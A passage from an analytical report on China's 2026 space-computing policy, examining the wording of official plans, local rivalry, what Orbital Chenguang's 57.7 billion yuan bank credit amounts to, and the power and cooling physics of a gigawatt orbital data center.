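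The outline came out about six weeks later. Its chapters on industry, infrastructure, science and computing don't name space computing, and neither do the draft's boxes of specific projects for those chapters. The drafters did include speculative technologies, listing quantum technology, fusion, brain-computer interfaces and 6G among the "future industries" and asteroid defense among the frontier research projects.

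Some of the outline would still help an orbital data center. Under commercial space, the government wants work on high-power energy systems, general-purpose satellite computers and reusable rockets. Under satellite internet, it wants a service that combines communication, navigation, sensing and computing (通导感算融合). Ordinary satellites need all of this too. The drafters revised the text during March, for example by adding research on "physical AI" to the box on robots. But a comparison with the extracts in China Electronics News' *“十五五”规划纲要中的半导体蓝图* (2026) shows that they did not change the wording on commercial space, satellite internet or the national computing network. CGTN's *China maps out ambitious space plans in 15th Five-Year Plan* summarizes the space goals at length, from satellite internet to a lunar research station, but does not mention data centers in orbit.

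The outline calls only for studying the case (论证) for building very large AI computing clusters on the ground, so the government was unlikely to promise one in space.

Ministry officials began to speak about space computing in April. On April 3 Zhao Ce, a deputy department head at MIIT, said the government should plan measures to guide the industry, support "qualified localities" and promote research on radiation-resistant chips and laser links, CGTN reported. Zhao suggested using space computing for remote sensing, better communications, emergencies and processing data for low-flying aircraft. All of these uses are on-orbit processing or close to it, and none needs a gigawatt of power.

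Zhao also warned of "pressing challenges" and wanted the industry to grow in an orderly way, according to the Global Times. Chinese officials often use "orderly" (有序) when they want an industry to grow but fear that every city will build at once.

Four days later, MIIT used a stronger verb, writing on its official WeChat account that China would "accelerate" the development of an industry ecosystem for space computing. The post relayed a state television report that quoted Xie Lina of CAICT, MIIT's own research institute. GMT8 Press' *Locking in the global "top echelon," China is accelerating the cultivation* (2026) reported that Xie placed China in the global "top tier". Shares in Chinese commercial space companies rose that day and then fell back.

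On April 21, the day after Orbital Chenguang announced its credit lines, Vice Minister Zhang Yunming, who ranks well above Zhao, spoke at a government press conference about industry in the first quarter. At the end of a list of plans for computing, most of them for data centers on the ground, Zhang said MIIT would "support" forward-looking research on space computing and "promote the orderly development" of the industry, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2026). Forward-looking research (前瞻研究) is work on technology that isn't ready for use. The press conference was a good opportunity for MIIT to endorse the startup's plan, but Zhang talked about research instead.

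### The plans of September and October

MIIT set out its position on September 7 in a five-year plan for information and communications, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), which gives space computing one clause in 20 pages. The ministry will "explore" (探索) forward-looking research on the technology and how to build an ecosystem around it. In the same paragraph, it will "accelerate" (加快) a national computing network and "deploy" (部署) clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more AI cards on the ground. The wording for clusters of that size had changed from "study the case" to "deploy" in six months, so the choice of verb does reflect changes in policy.

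The plan has 13 numerical targets and 13 boxes of specific projects, none of which covers space computing. Its target for AI computing is 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, about six times the 2025 level, with no share set aside for orbit. Elsewhere in the plan, MIIT uses "explore" for stratospheric airships and solar-powered drones that would carry telephone signals, and orbital data centers probably belong in the same category for now.

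The ministry is firmer about technology that communications satellites need. It wants internet satellites that can each carry more than 100 gigabits a second, with laser or radio links between them and processing on board (星上处理). On a communications satellite, on-board processing usually means decoding and routing signals rather than running an AI model. The plan also calls for faster work on 100-gigabit laser equipment, which a data center in orbit would need.

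The Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) reports the plan's investment figure, about $566 billion over five years. According to a note in the plan, this total includes investment by telecom operators and large internet companies. It is a forecast of spending across the whole industry, not a ministry fund that companies can apply to.

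The second plan came from a more powerful body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It issued the national plan for informatization on October 23. National Business Daily's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026) quotes the plan's clause on space computing, which again begins with "explore", followed by forward-looking research and 技术布局 (roughly, getting into position technologically). The commission uses stronger verbs for other projects, promising to "accelerate" the computing network on the ground and to "implement" a national blockchain network.

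Although both clauses are short, National Business Daily put space computing in its headline, and so did the news site TMTPost when it reported the MIIT plan in September.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Who stands behind it | Verb | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | CASC's program | State-owned company | build | Gigawatt-level infrastructure in space |
| March | Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan | National legislature | none | Space computing not named in the relevant chapters |
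| April 3 | Zhao Ce's speech | Deputy head of an MIIT department | support, promote | Qualified localities; research on chips and laser links |
| April 7 | WeChat post | MIIT, relaying state television | accelerate | An industry ecosystem |
| April 21 | Zhang Yunming's remarks | MIIT vice minister | support, promote | Research; orderly development |
| September 7 | Information and communications plan | MIIT | explore | Research; an ecosystem |
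| October 23 | Informatization plan | Central Party commission | explore | Research; technological positioning |

The verbs became weaker over the year. The ministry may have lost some enthusiasm after the spring, but a simpler explanation is that officials are more careful in a document that someone will check in 2030 than in a speech. The Party commission and MIIT both used "explore", so it looks like an agreed position.

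### Beijing's center and its rivals

The city of Beijing has at least four efforts in space computing. The science and technology commission supports Orbital Chenguang and the Astro-future Institute. The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center opened in Haidian District on June 29. A different agency, the city's bureau of economy and information technology, approved it, and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications leads it with several companies, according to the Securities Daily's *北京加码布局太空算力产业* (2026).

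The center combines a company with an alliance and has 30 expert advisers. At the opening, the alliance had 108 prospective members, including some companies owned by the central government. The Beijing government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) lists the center's six research areas: chips, computing payloads, satellite platforms, AI models, cloud software and satellite applications. When preparations began in April, Zhou reported that the center's subjects included power and cooling. The June list doesn't name either, though work on satellite platforms may include both. The list also omits assembly in orbit, which Orbital Chenguang's large site would need.

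When the center opened, the university gained ground stations in Beijing and Hefei for its own satellite constellation, Tiansuan. Its engineers therefore have those satellites to promote and no obvious reason to prioritize Orbital Chenguang's.

*多地前瞻布局太空算力领域* (He Wangjuan 贺王娟, Securities Daily, 2026) describes the other two efforts, which belong to districts. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a manufacturing zone in the south of the city known as E-Town, founded a space computing institute to create an innovation center. Shijingshan District, in the west, hosted the launch of an industry alliance and the unveiling of a computing satellite on May 29. On the same day, the national supercomputing center in Tianjin formed a research group with other organizations. Solar panel makers founded an alliance for energy in space on June 2, and a national computer industry association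 set up a space computing committee on June 3.

That committee was the second of its kind. The other, which the Global Times calls China's first industry-wide platform for space computing, started at the April conference where Zhao spoke. It is meant to coordinate research on chips, laser links, cooling and solar power, and to prepare technical standards. The June committee received more than 100 applications from organizations in much the same fields. Ding Botao, the Shanghai researcher, told Liu Yihe that the number of new bodies reflects official concern about fragmentation, and that they could help with planning and pooling resources. He may be right about the motive, but having two committees for one small industry could also add to the fragmentation.

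In September, four places near one another proposed a "space computing industry corridor": E-Town, the new city of Xiong'an, Langfang (a city between Beijing and Tianjin) and Tianjin's development zone. Zhu reports that each chose a role that fits what it already has. E-Town would make the rockets and satellites, and Tianjin would contribute its supercomputers. Xiong'an has the headquarters of China's state satellite internet company, and Langfang has large data centers on the ground with very fast connections to Beijing.

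This division of labor is sensible, but the four places have only launched an initiative (倡议), an invitation to cooperate. Zhu gives no budget for it. MIIT's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, spoke at the conference where they announced it, but Zhu reports only remarks about computing on the ground.

### Why cities want the industry

A Chinese city keeps part of the tax that local companies pay, and economic growth helps its leaders' careers. If a new industry succeeds, the cities that attracted its first companies may keep the factories and suppliers for decades. A city can start with an institute or an alliance, which costs little compared with a satellite factory. If it waits for proof that the industry will succeed, the companies may have already settled elsewhere.

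The central government encourages this to some extent. Its outline promises pilot zones for future industries in places with strong research and an industrial base, so cities have good reason to show they have both. Zhao gave the same encouragement to "qualified localities" for space computing in particular. Guo Tao (郭涛), an e-commerce analyst, told He Wangjuan that cities were building on their existing strengths, as the corridor's members later did.

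The central government also knows how this competition can go wrong, because it recently happened with data centers on the ground. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments raced to build them to meet official targets, often without checking the power supply or the demand. *织就算力一张网* (2026), a July feature in the Guiyang Daily, describes the result as "computing islands" (算力孤岛), scattered sites with incompatible standards. A manager at one supercomputing company told the newspaper that scheduling work across a network of centers had raised the use of its equipment from less than 50% of capacity to full load.

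The outline's remedies include building new infrastructure somewhat ahead of demand but "not excessively" so (不过度超前), and listing what local governments may and may not offer to attract investors. Schaefer sees its call for "orderly construction" of computing facilities as the central government taking back control over where they go. A city that spent heavily on an orbital data center before anyone wanted to rent one would be making the same mistake at much greater expense, which would explain why the ministries keep using the word "orderly" about space.

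### One national program or several local ones

Some evidence supports TechRepublic's description of Orbital Chenguang's backing as "a coordinated national effort". CASC presented its gigawatt program under the guidance of two central bodies. Guo Liang of CAICT told the People's Daily in July that in China's model, the "national team" would lay the foundation and private companies would add to it. The same article reports that more than ten leading companies, including the rocket maker LandSpace and the telecom equipment maker ZTE, had taken on problems from a list of ten research projects. Xinhua has reported that China started a feasibility study for a computing constellation. China doesn't publish all its military plans, so the public texts could understate what the state intends.

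The evidence better fits the other possibility, that cities and companies are leading while the central government permits their projects, pays for some research and watches for waste. A coordinated program would normally have one lead organization and one design, but even within Beijing several sponsors have separate projects. Lu Jianhua, the Tsinghua professor, told the People's Daily there was agreement that China should do space computing, but that people were "still exploring" how. A feasibility study also comes before a decision.

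General pressure on Chinese banks to lend to technology companies could explain the credit, even without a national program. Triolo reports that large banks were expanding this lending in March, with some aiming for growth of around 30% in loans to innovative firms. A bank under that pressure has a reason to offer credit to a well-connected space startup, even if no minister has mentioned the company.

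The central government may not stay cautious. Commercial spaceflight got one passing mention in the previous five-year plan, as Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes in the DigiChina collection, and in the current plan it is one of ten new industries the government wants to develop. Space computing could gain priority in the same way. Orbital Chenguang doesn't intend to start mass production until 2031, the first year of the 16th Five-Year Plan, and should still be testing satellites until then, so "explore" is a reasonable verb for the project now. If the next outline, due in March 2031, still has no target or named project for computing in orbit, the company will have to build its gigawatt data center without a national commitment.

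## What a 57.7 billion yuan credit line amounts to

Without a national commitment, Orbital Chenguang has to get its money from investors and banks. The company has not said that it has borrowed any of the 57.7 billion yuan, and the documents behind that figure probably don't oblige any of the 12 banks to lend.

### From an agreement to a loan

A Chinese company usually goes through five steps to get a large bank loan:

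1. The bank signs a strategic cooperation agreement with the company or gives it a letter of intent. Either may name a sum, which bankers call indicative credit (意向性授信).
2. The company applies for a formal credit line. The bank's credit officers study its accounts and plans, and the bank approves a limit, often for a year at a time.
3. The company meets the bank's conditions, such as finding a guarantor, pledging collateral or raising part of the money from shareholders.
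4. The two sign a loan contract that sets the amount, purpose, interest rate and repayment dates.
5. The company draws down the loan and later repays it. For large payments, the bank usually sends the money straight to the supplier, so that the borrower can't spend it on something else.

Shanghai Shunhao New Materials (顺灏股份), a listed paper and packaging company that owns part of Orbital Chenguang, describes the second step in *关于公司向银行申请综合授信额度的公告* (2026). In August its board decided to apply to three banks for credit lines totaling 310 million yuan. Later contracts will set the amount, length and form of any borrowing, and Shunhao can reuse the credit as it repays. The lines cover loans and other kinds of credit, such as acceptance bills, where the bank promises to pay Shunhao's supplier at a later date and Shunhao receives no cash.

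Huaxia is one of the three banks and also one of Orbital Chenguang's 12. Shunhao asked it for 80 million yuan. If the startup's total were split evenly among its 12 banks, Huaxia's share would be about 4.8 billion yuan, or 60 times as much. Shunhao has about 1.8 billion yuan of net assets and an established business, so Huaxia's credit officers probably did not examine the two sums in the same way.

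A firm commitment to lend is more specific. In December 2026 the listed company Heshun Electric (和顺电气) announced a loan commitment letter (贷款承诺函) from a branch of China Merchants Bank, another of the 12. The branch agreed to lend up to 54 million yuan for up to 36 months, only for buying back Heshun's own shares, according to National Business Daily's *和顺电气：取得金融机构回购专项贷款承诺函* (2026). Orbital Chenguang's announcement covers about a thousand times as much money but doesn't give the length or purpose of any loan.

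Under Chinese law, a signed loan contract clearly binds the bank. If the bank doesn't lend the agreed amount on the agreed date, the Civil Code requires it to compensate the borrower for the resulting losses. A commitment letter or signed credit agreement can also bind the bank if its terms are definite enough, but a letter of intent usually can't. In a 2023 interpretation of the Code, the Supreme People's Court said that a letter expressing only an intention to do business is not even a promise to sign a contract later. Even loan contracts tend to let the bank stop lending if the borrower's finances get worse, so the company can't be sure of the money until it arrives.

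Neither the company nor the banks have published the terms of the 12 lines, and it is unknown which step they have reached. The mix of strategic agreements and letters of intent suggests they are at the first step. ChinaVenture's *轨道辰光近日完成新一轮融资* (2026) describes the documents in almost the same words as the Shanghai Securities News, so both outlets probably took the wording from the company. Some of the banks may have approved formal limits since April, but Orbital Chenguang would have had good reason to announce that.

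### Announced credit and actual borrowing

Chinese companies often arrange far more credit than they expect to use, partly because an unused line costs them little. In November 2026 the board of Victory Giant (胜宏科技), a large manufacturer of circuit boards, approved applications to banks for 70.7 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *胜宏科技：拟向多家银行申请合计707亿元授信额度*. That is more than Orbital Chenguang's total, and three banks are on both companies' lists. Victory Giant's lines would cover working capital, trade finance, bills, letters of credit and project loans. But unlike Orbital Chenguang, Victory Giant has factories and customers, so it could borrow much of that sum and repay it.

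Shunhao's guarantees are a small example of how far a credit ceiling can exceed the amount in use. In August, the company agreed to guarantee up to 140 million yuan of a subsidiary's bank credit. Its outstanding guarantees then came to 12.54 million yuan, or 9% of the ceiling, according to *关于为全资子公司向银行申请综合授信额度提供担保的公告* (2026). The comparison is rough because the board had only just approved the new ceiling.

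The property crisis is a more serious warning. In November 2022 China's largest state banks, including three of the 12, announced more than a trillion yuan of indicative credit for property developers after the government asked them to support the industry. Country Garden, one of the developers the banks named, defaulted on its foreign bonds less than a year later. It was one of the biggest developers in China and had a long borrowing record, but the credit the state banks had announced still didn't provide enough cash when its sales collapsed.

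### Who owns the 12 banks

"State bank credit" fairly describes most of the 57.7 billion yuan, but not all of the banks' state owners are part of the central government.

| Type of bank | Banks | Main shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Large state banks | Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of Communications | Finance ministry and other central bodies |
| National banks led by central state groups | China CITIC Bank, China Everbright Bank, China Merchants Bank | CITIC Group, Everbright Group, China Merchants Group |
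| National banks with large local state shareholders | Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, Industrial Bank, Huaxia Bank | State bodies and companies from Shanghai, Fujian and Beijing respectively |
| National bank with mainly private shareholders | China Minsheng Bank | Private companies and an insurer |
| City banks | Bank of Beijing, Bank of Hangzhou | City-owned companies and other investors |

Even Minsheng has some ties to the state. Its large shareholders include the insurer Dajia, which took over Anbang's business after the government seized Anbang in 2018. The Bank of Beijing's ownership is also mixed, since its largest single shareholder has long been the Dutch bank ING.

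Companies owned by the city of Beijing are among the main shareholders of both Huaxia and the Bank of Beijing. The city is also Orbital Chenguang's most important political backer, so these two banks had a local reason to sign. The Bank of Hangzhou doesn't fit this explanation, since it is based in the province that backs the competing Three-Body constellation. It may have wanted a new client in Beijing.

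The list doesn't include the China Development Bank, which the central government founded in 1994 to lend to infrastructure and other national priorities. It makes the kind of long-term loans that a project running to 2035 would need. If the central government had decided to fund a gigawatt of data centers in orbit with bank loans, the China Development Bank would be the obvious lender. Its absence doesn't rule out such a decision, but it is more consistent with 12 banks competing for a client.

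### Why a bank would sign

Signing a letter of intent costs a bank very little. A bank has to hold capital against a loan, and usually against a binding promise to lend, but not against a letter that promises nothing. In return for signing, the bank may get the company's accounts. Orbital Chenguang announced three share sales in the first half of 2026, and it needs a bank to hold the proceeds until it spends them. The bank might later finance the company's suppliers or earn fees when the company lists on a stock exchange. A bank can sign many such letters and be satisfied if a few of the clients become large.

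Officials also want banks to lend more to technology companies. In 2023 the Communist Party leadership named technology finance first among five priorities for the financial system, and some large banks took this seriously enough to aim for 30% growth in loans to innovative firms. A strategic agreement lets a bank show that it is trying, with no risk of a bad loan until it lends.

The central bank makes such lending cheaper. In April 2024 the People's Bank of China set up a 500 billion yuan program, which it later enlarged, for loans to technology companies and for equipment upgrades. A bank decides whether to lend to an eligible company, and can then borrow 60% of the amount from the central bank at a low rate. This makes a good loan more profitable, but the bank still bears the whole loss if the borrower fails, and it gets no central bank funding for unused credit lines. The program therefore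 gives the 12 banks a reason to lend to sound technology companies, but much less reason to lend billions to an unproven one.

More support of this kind is on the way. At an August press conference, Yao Jun (姚珺), who heads MIIT's planning department, promised a program to bring technology, industry and finance together, Cailian Press (财联社) reported in *工信部：未来五年加快打造航空航天、智能机器人等新兴支柱产业* (2026). MIIT also named aerospace there as one of the "emerging pillar industries" it wants to build up. A bank can therefore present a loan to a satellite company as support for a national priority, although the ministry has only promised to "explore" space computing.

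Large banks can take a real risk on a space company another way, through the financial asset investment companies (AICs) they own, which can buy shares in young firms and profit if they grow. In the summer of 2026, i-Space, the rocket maker with its own computing subsidiary, received nearly 1 billion yuan as the first installment of a funding round, mostly from AICs, according to Zang Xiaosong's (臧晓松) *行业发展进入关键阶段 商业航天企业近期密集融资* (2026) in the Securities Times.

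Something similar may have happened at Orbital Chenguang. ChinaVenture's list of investors in the June share sale includes 工融顺禧 and 建信北京, whose names suggest links to the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Construction Bank. Neither bank was among the 12 that offered credit in April, but if the names are a good guide, the two may have more money at risk in the company than those 12 do.

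### What it would cost to borrow the money

In November 2026 the energy company Shunfa Hengneng (顺发恒能) said it would apply to the China Development Bank for up to 1.45 billion yuan to build and run a gas-fired power plant. The 12-year loan would have an interest rate of 2.8%, according to 金融界's *顺发恒能拟申请不超14.5亿元综合授信，控股股东万向集团拟无偿担保* (2026). The bank still has to approve these terms, and the company's parent, Wanxiang Group, plans to guarantee the full amount.

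At the same rate, Orbital Chenguang would pay about 1.6 billion yuan ($235 million) a year in interest if it borrowed the full 57.7 billion. The Astro-future Institute received at least 140 million yuan from the city and Lenovo, which would cover about a month of that interest. The actual rate would almost certainly be higher, because banks are familiar with power plants, while Orbital Chenguang is a startup testing its first satellite and has no backer like Wanxiang.

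The company also has to repay what it borrows. Equal payments over 12 years would come to about 5.7 billion yuan a year, including interest. But chips in orbit may need replacing after five or six years, and a cautious bank would want its money back before they wear out. Repaying over five years would take about 12.5 billion yuan a year.

Orbital Chenguang has no known income near this scale. Shunhao told investors in *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026), a notice dated December 1, that the startup had yet to make a profit. Shunhao also warned that Chenguang-1's test business depends on how many orders it gets. ADA Space, an older company that builds and operates satellites, had revenue of about 703 million yuan in 2025, less than half the interest Orbital Chenguang would owe if it drew its full credit.

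Income could be years away. At an online session in September, an investor asked Shunhao how it judged the risk of a project that would take five to ten years to become commercial. Shunhao's managers said they were firmly optimistic and didn't dispute the estimate, according to the company's record of the session, *顺灏股份投资者关系活动记录表* (2026). If Orbital Chenguang drew the full credit line today and paid only interest for those five to ten years, the interest would come to 8 to 16 billion yuan before it had a commercial product.

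Nobody would borrow the whole sum at once. A loan of 100 million yuan towards a second test satellite would cost 2.8 million yuan a year at the same rate, which the company could pay out of shareholders' money. If the banks do lend to it in the next few years, the loans will probably be about that size. The agreements that two other computing firms signed with the Agricultural Bank and ICBC in September similarly start with a first installment of a tenth of the total.

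### What the banks would ask for

Before lending several billion yuan, a bank would want to know what it could recover if the company failed. If the data center were on the ground, the bank could sell the building, the grid connection and perhaps the chips. It can't physically repossess a satellite 750 kilometers up. It could take over the legal rights to the satellite, but it would then need an operator and paying customers. Insurers cover many launches and often the first year in orbit, but they would charge a lot for a new design and don't insure against a lack of customers.

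Banks would also expect shareholders to put in a large sum first. China requires the owners of most big construction and equipment projects to provide at least 20% of the cost themselves. If regulators applied that rule to an orbital data center, Orbital Chenguang would need about 14.4 billion yuan from shareholders before it could borrow the full 57.7 billion. The combined total of about 72.1 billion yuan would still be far less than a gigawatt is likely to cost.

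A guarantee from a richer backer would help. Shunhao, a listed company with a large stake in Orbital Chenguang, is an obvious candidate, but in August it said that neither it nor its subsidiaries guaranteed the debts of any company outside its consolidated accounts, which includes Orbital Chenguang. Shunhao's net assets equal only about 3% of the credit line, so its guarantee would add little anyway.

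The city of Beijing is far richer, but Chinese budget law generally bars local governments from guaranteeing companies' debts, to stop them from building up hidden liabilities. The city could still pay part of the interest, buy more shares or sign a long contract to rent computing in orbit. The contract would probably do more than another strategic agreement to help the company get bank loans, because it would provide income to repay them.

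### Money from shareholders

The best-documented investment in Orbital Chenguang comes from Shunhao. On January 13, 2026, Shunhao's board approved investing about 75 million yuan in new shares, according to *第六届董事会第十二次会议决议公告* (2026). Zhang Shancong, who chairs Orbital Chenguang and is also a director of Shunhao, abstained. The final amount may have differed, because *Progress announcement on capital increase and related transactions* mentions a development involving another shareholder before the companies signed the agreement.

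Shunhao's disclosures also help estimate the size of the April share sale. Shunhao chose not to buy shares in a round that its shareholders discussed in March, which cut its stake from 27.8% to 23.8%, according to *关于放弃参股公司优先认缴出资权暨关联交易的进展公告* (2026). For a drop that large, new shares must have made up about 14.5% of the company. The round was almost certainly the Pre-A1. A partnership connected to Shunhao planned to pay 25 million yuan for some of the new shares, so the whole round should have raised more than that.

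The June sale was probably smaller as a share of the company. It raised the registered capital from about 9.54 million to 10.02 million yuan, as *百度旗下基金等入股太空算力公司轨道辰光* (2026) reported from company records, so the new shares made up just under 5% of the total. Registered capital counts only the face value of shares, and investors in a promising startup pay much more than that. Shunhao's planned investment was more than seven times Orbital Chenguang's registered capital. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the company is nearly out of money, and it doesn't show what Baidu and the other investors paid.

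The 140 million yuan for the institute, Shunhao's 75 million and the partnership's 25 million add up to about 240 million yuan, or 0.4% of the bank credit. The true total is higher, perhaps several times as high, because this sum leaves out the city funds and most of the other investors. But a full drawdown might require 14.4 billion yuan, which is 60 times the 240 million.

Other Chinese space companies have raised sums that are easier to compare with this than with the credit lines.

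| Company | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital Chenguang | 57.7 billion yuan | Credit agreements and letters of intent; no known drawdown |
| Emposat (航天驭星), ground stations | nearly 2 billion yuan | Shares sold over three rounds |
| Zhongke Xingyun, computing constellation | 1.5 billion yuan | Registered capital; amount paid so far not known |
| i-Space, rockets | nearly 1 billion yuan | First installment from a share sale |
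| Comospace (中科天算), orbital computing | hundreds of millions of yuan | Shares sold in an early round |
| Xingyong Space, orbital computing | 218.6 million yuan | Registered capital |
| Astro-future Institute | at least 140 million yuan | Funding from Beijing and Lenovo |

Excluding the credit, the amounts in the table total between 5 and 6 billion yuan, about a tenth of what the 12 banks reportedly offered a single startup.

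Comospace is the closest match, because it also wants a large data center in orbit. Caixin's *Chinese Data-Centers-in-Space Firm Raises Fresh Funds* (2026) reports that Comospace plans to have 10,000 Chinese-made GPUs there by 2030 and that its investors include the Shanghai Future Industry Fund and Shenzhen Capital Group. Comospace was founded in June 2024, a few months before Orbital Chenguang. Hundreds of millions of yuan therefore seems to be about what a well-regarded Chinese company in this field can raise from shareholders in its second year.

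Zhongke Xingyun's 1.5 billion yuan is less certain than cash but much firmer than a letter of intent. Three investment vehicles from Hefei hold 42.7% of the company, Yicai reports, so their share is about 640 million yuan. They are legally required to pay it in, though they may take years. If the company can't pay its debts, its creditors can demand the money early. Orbital Chenguang's suppliers couldn't demand money from a bank that had only signed a letter of intent.

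The rise in Shunhao's share price has not brought Orbital Chenguang any money directly, because the people buying the shares paid other investors for them. After the consortium's meeting on November 27 and the FCC's approval of Starmind, the shares rose so fast that Shunhao had to publish the December 1 notice, in which it warned that they cost 167 times its yearly earnings, against 21 times for the paper industry. Shunhao could sell new shares at the high price and pass the proceeds on to Orbital Chenguang, but it has announced no such plan. It told investors that Orbital Chenguang's business would not affect Shunhao directly in the short term.

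A private company doesn't have to announce its loans, so Orbital Chenguang could have borrowed something since April without outsiders knowing. A large loan would be harder to hide. Banks that take equipment or unpaid invoices as collateral normally record their claim in the central bank's national registry, which the public can search, and Shunhao would have to disclose any guarantee it gave. A contract to lend even 1% of the April total for a particular group of satellites, with a rate and a repayment date, would be much better evidence of the banks' confidence than the total itself.

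## Whether a gigawatt can be powered and cooled in orbit

Even if the 12 banks lent Orbital Chenguang all the money it wanted, the company would have to collect a gigawatt of power in orbit and get rid of a gigawatt of heat. That would take several square kilometers of solar panels and one or two square kilometers of radiators. No known law of physics rules this out, but a gigawatt is about 4,650 times what the largest solar arrays in orbit can supply. Those arrays, on the International Space Station, produce up to 215 kilowatts, according to NASA.

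### Collecting the power

Above the atmosphere, each square meter facing the sun receives 1,361 watts of sunlight. Good satellite solar cells turn about 30% of that, or 408 watts, into electricity. A gigawatt therefore requires at least 2.45 square kilometers of cells, equal to a square about 1.6 kilometers on a side.

That minimum assumes new cells, perfect wiring and nothing on board except computers. Turyshev works through a one-megawatt example with more realistic losses. Its figures, multiplied by a thousand, imply these areas for a gigawatt.

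| Assumption added at each step | Solar panels for 1 GW of computing |
|---|---|
| 30% of sunlight becomes electricity, with no losses | 2.45 km² |
| Panels yield only 300 watts per square meter | 3.3 km² |
| Cooling, steering and communications need 25% extra | 4.2 km² |
| Wiring and power conversion lose 8% | 4.5 km² |
| Panels also recharge batteries, with 5% of the time in shadow | 4.8 km² |
| Cells lose 15% of their output with age | 5.6 km² |

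The losses more than double the area. Starcloud is more optimistic. Its proposed five-gigawatt center has solar arrays covering four kilometers by four, or 3.2 square kilometers per gigawatt, so it would need either better cells or far smaller losses than Turyshev expects. *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* (2026) cites the proposal as a model for other giant structures in orbit.

NSDPI exaggerates how much sunlight is lost on the way to the ground, repeating a claim that the loss is about 95%. On a clear day at noon, roughly 1,000 of the 1,361 watts per square meter reach the surface. Orbit's advantage comes mostly from avoiding night, clouds and a low Sun. NSDPI also mislabels the yearly cost of a kilowatt on the ground, $570 to $3,000, as a price "per kWh".

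### Eclipses and batteries

The dawn-dusk orbit has less darkness than almost any other low orbit, but at 700 to 800 kilometers a satellite still has eclipses for about a quarter of the year. Around one solstice, the tilt of the Earth's axis adds to the few degrees by which the orbit misses the poles, and the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. The Beijing Daily nonetheless described the sunlight as uninterrupted 24 hours a day, and *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) also assumes there are no eclipses.

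Satellites in similar orbits have eclipse seasons every year. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. JPL's *SMAP Quick Facts Summary Table* lists its altitude as 685 kilometers, and JPL's *SMAP On-Orbit Events List for Instrument Data Users* shows an eclipse season from about May 6 to August 5, with a peak around June 21. PROBA-2, a European satellite that watches the Sun, has its season between mid-November and the end of January, according to ESA. The months differ because SMAP crosses the equator northward at dusk and PROBA-2 does so at dawn. An operator with several data centers could put some in each kind of orbit so that they were never all in eclipse season at once. It would have to keep the two groups at different altitudes, or their satellites would meet nearly head-on.

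PROBA-2's longest eclipses last 18 minutes, and Turyshev's formula gives about the same for an orbit at 750 kilometers. A gigawatt site would draw about 1.25 gigawatts including cooling and other equipment, so it would need 375 megawatt-hours to run through an 18-minute eclipse. If its batteries stored 200 watt-hours per kilogram when new and were never drained by more than 80%, the site would need about 2,900 tonnes of them, allowing for a 20% loss of capacity with age. Turyshev's one-megawatt example leaves out batteries.

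The operator could also stop computing during eclipses. There would be about 1,200 a year, averaging perhaps 14 minutes each, so computing would stop for roughly 3% of the year. Batteries to keep it running would add 5% to 9% to the 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes that Turyshev's figures imply for the rest of the site. Pausing therefore looks better unless customers insist on uninterrupted service. However, chips that warm up and cool down 1,200 times a year wear out sooner, and a training run would have to save its progress before each eclipse.

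In an ordinary low orbit, eclipses can last 35 minutes and occur on nearly all of the roughly 5,300 orbits a year. A data center there would need twice the batteries and about 60% more solar panels. NSDPI recommends the sunnier orbit, but the cost model it uses assumes satellites spend only 60% of their time in sunlight. That assumption alone makes the model's price for a gigawatt too high for a site like Beijing's.

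### Why a cold sky doesn't cool a chip

Space, which Cheng Bin calls a "natural cold store", can cool a chip only if something carries the chip's heat away. A vacuum contains almost no matter to do this, which is why thermos flasks have a vacuum between their walls.

Heat can still leave as infrared radiation, but a chip is too small to radiate much. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to *AsterMind V1* (2026). If its package had 200 square centimeters of exposed surface, it would have to reach about 640°C to radiate heat as fast as it produced it, and it would fail well below that temperature. The cold sky helps only by sending almost no heat back.

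So the satellite has to spread the heat over a large panel. A panel radiates according to the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the heat it radiates, in watts. Emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits, from 0 to 1. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the radiating area in square meters, counting both faces if both are exposed to the sky, and T is the temperature in kelvins, or degrees Celsius plus 273.

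At 300 K (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each face of a radiator panel sheds 413 watts per square meter. A panel that radiates from both faces sheds about 830, so a gigawatt takes 1.2 square kilometers of panel. The heat radiated rises with the fourth power of temperature, so at 330 K (57°C) the same panel sheds 1,210 watts per square meter, and the area needed falls to 0.83 square kilometers.

The panel also absorbs heat. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter on average, and from 750 kilometers up it covers more than a quarter of the sky. A two-sided panel held edge-on to the Sun would absorb 100 to 170 watts per square meter from the Earth, depending on its angle, plus a little stray sunlight. Turyshev allows for 150 watts per square meter of radiating surface, or 300 watts per square meter of two-sided panel.

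| Heat absorbed per square meter of panel | Panel at 300 K (27°C) | Panel at 330 K (57°C) | Panel at 350 K (77°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 km² | 0.83 km² | 0.65 km² |
| 150 watts | 1.48 km² | 0.94 km² | 0.72 km² |
| 300 watts | 1.90 km² | 1.10 km² | 0.81 km² |

These areas are for exactly one gigawatt of heat. Cooling and other equipment would add about a quarter more heat. Turyshev also assumes that other parts of the spacecraft block 15% of the radiator's view, and gets the equivalent of 2.5 square kilometers of radiating surface at 350 K, or 1.25 square kilometers of panel if both faces radiate equally well.

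A panel's cooling also depends on its angle to the Sun. If a panel at 300 K turned one face fully to the Sun, even a white coating that absorbed only 20% of the light would take in another 272 watts per square meter. A panel already absorbing 150 watts per square meter would lose 40% of its cooling.

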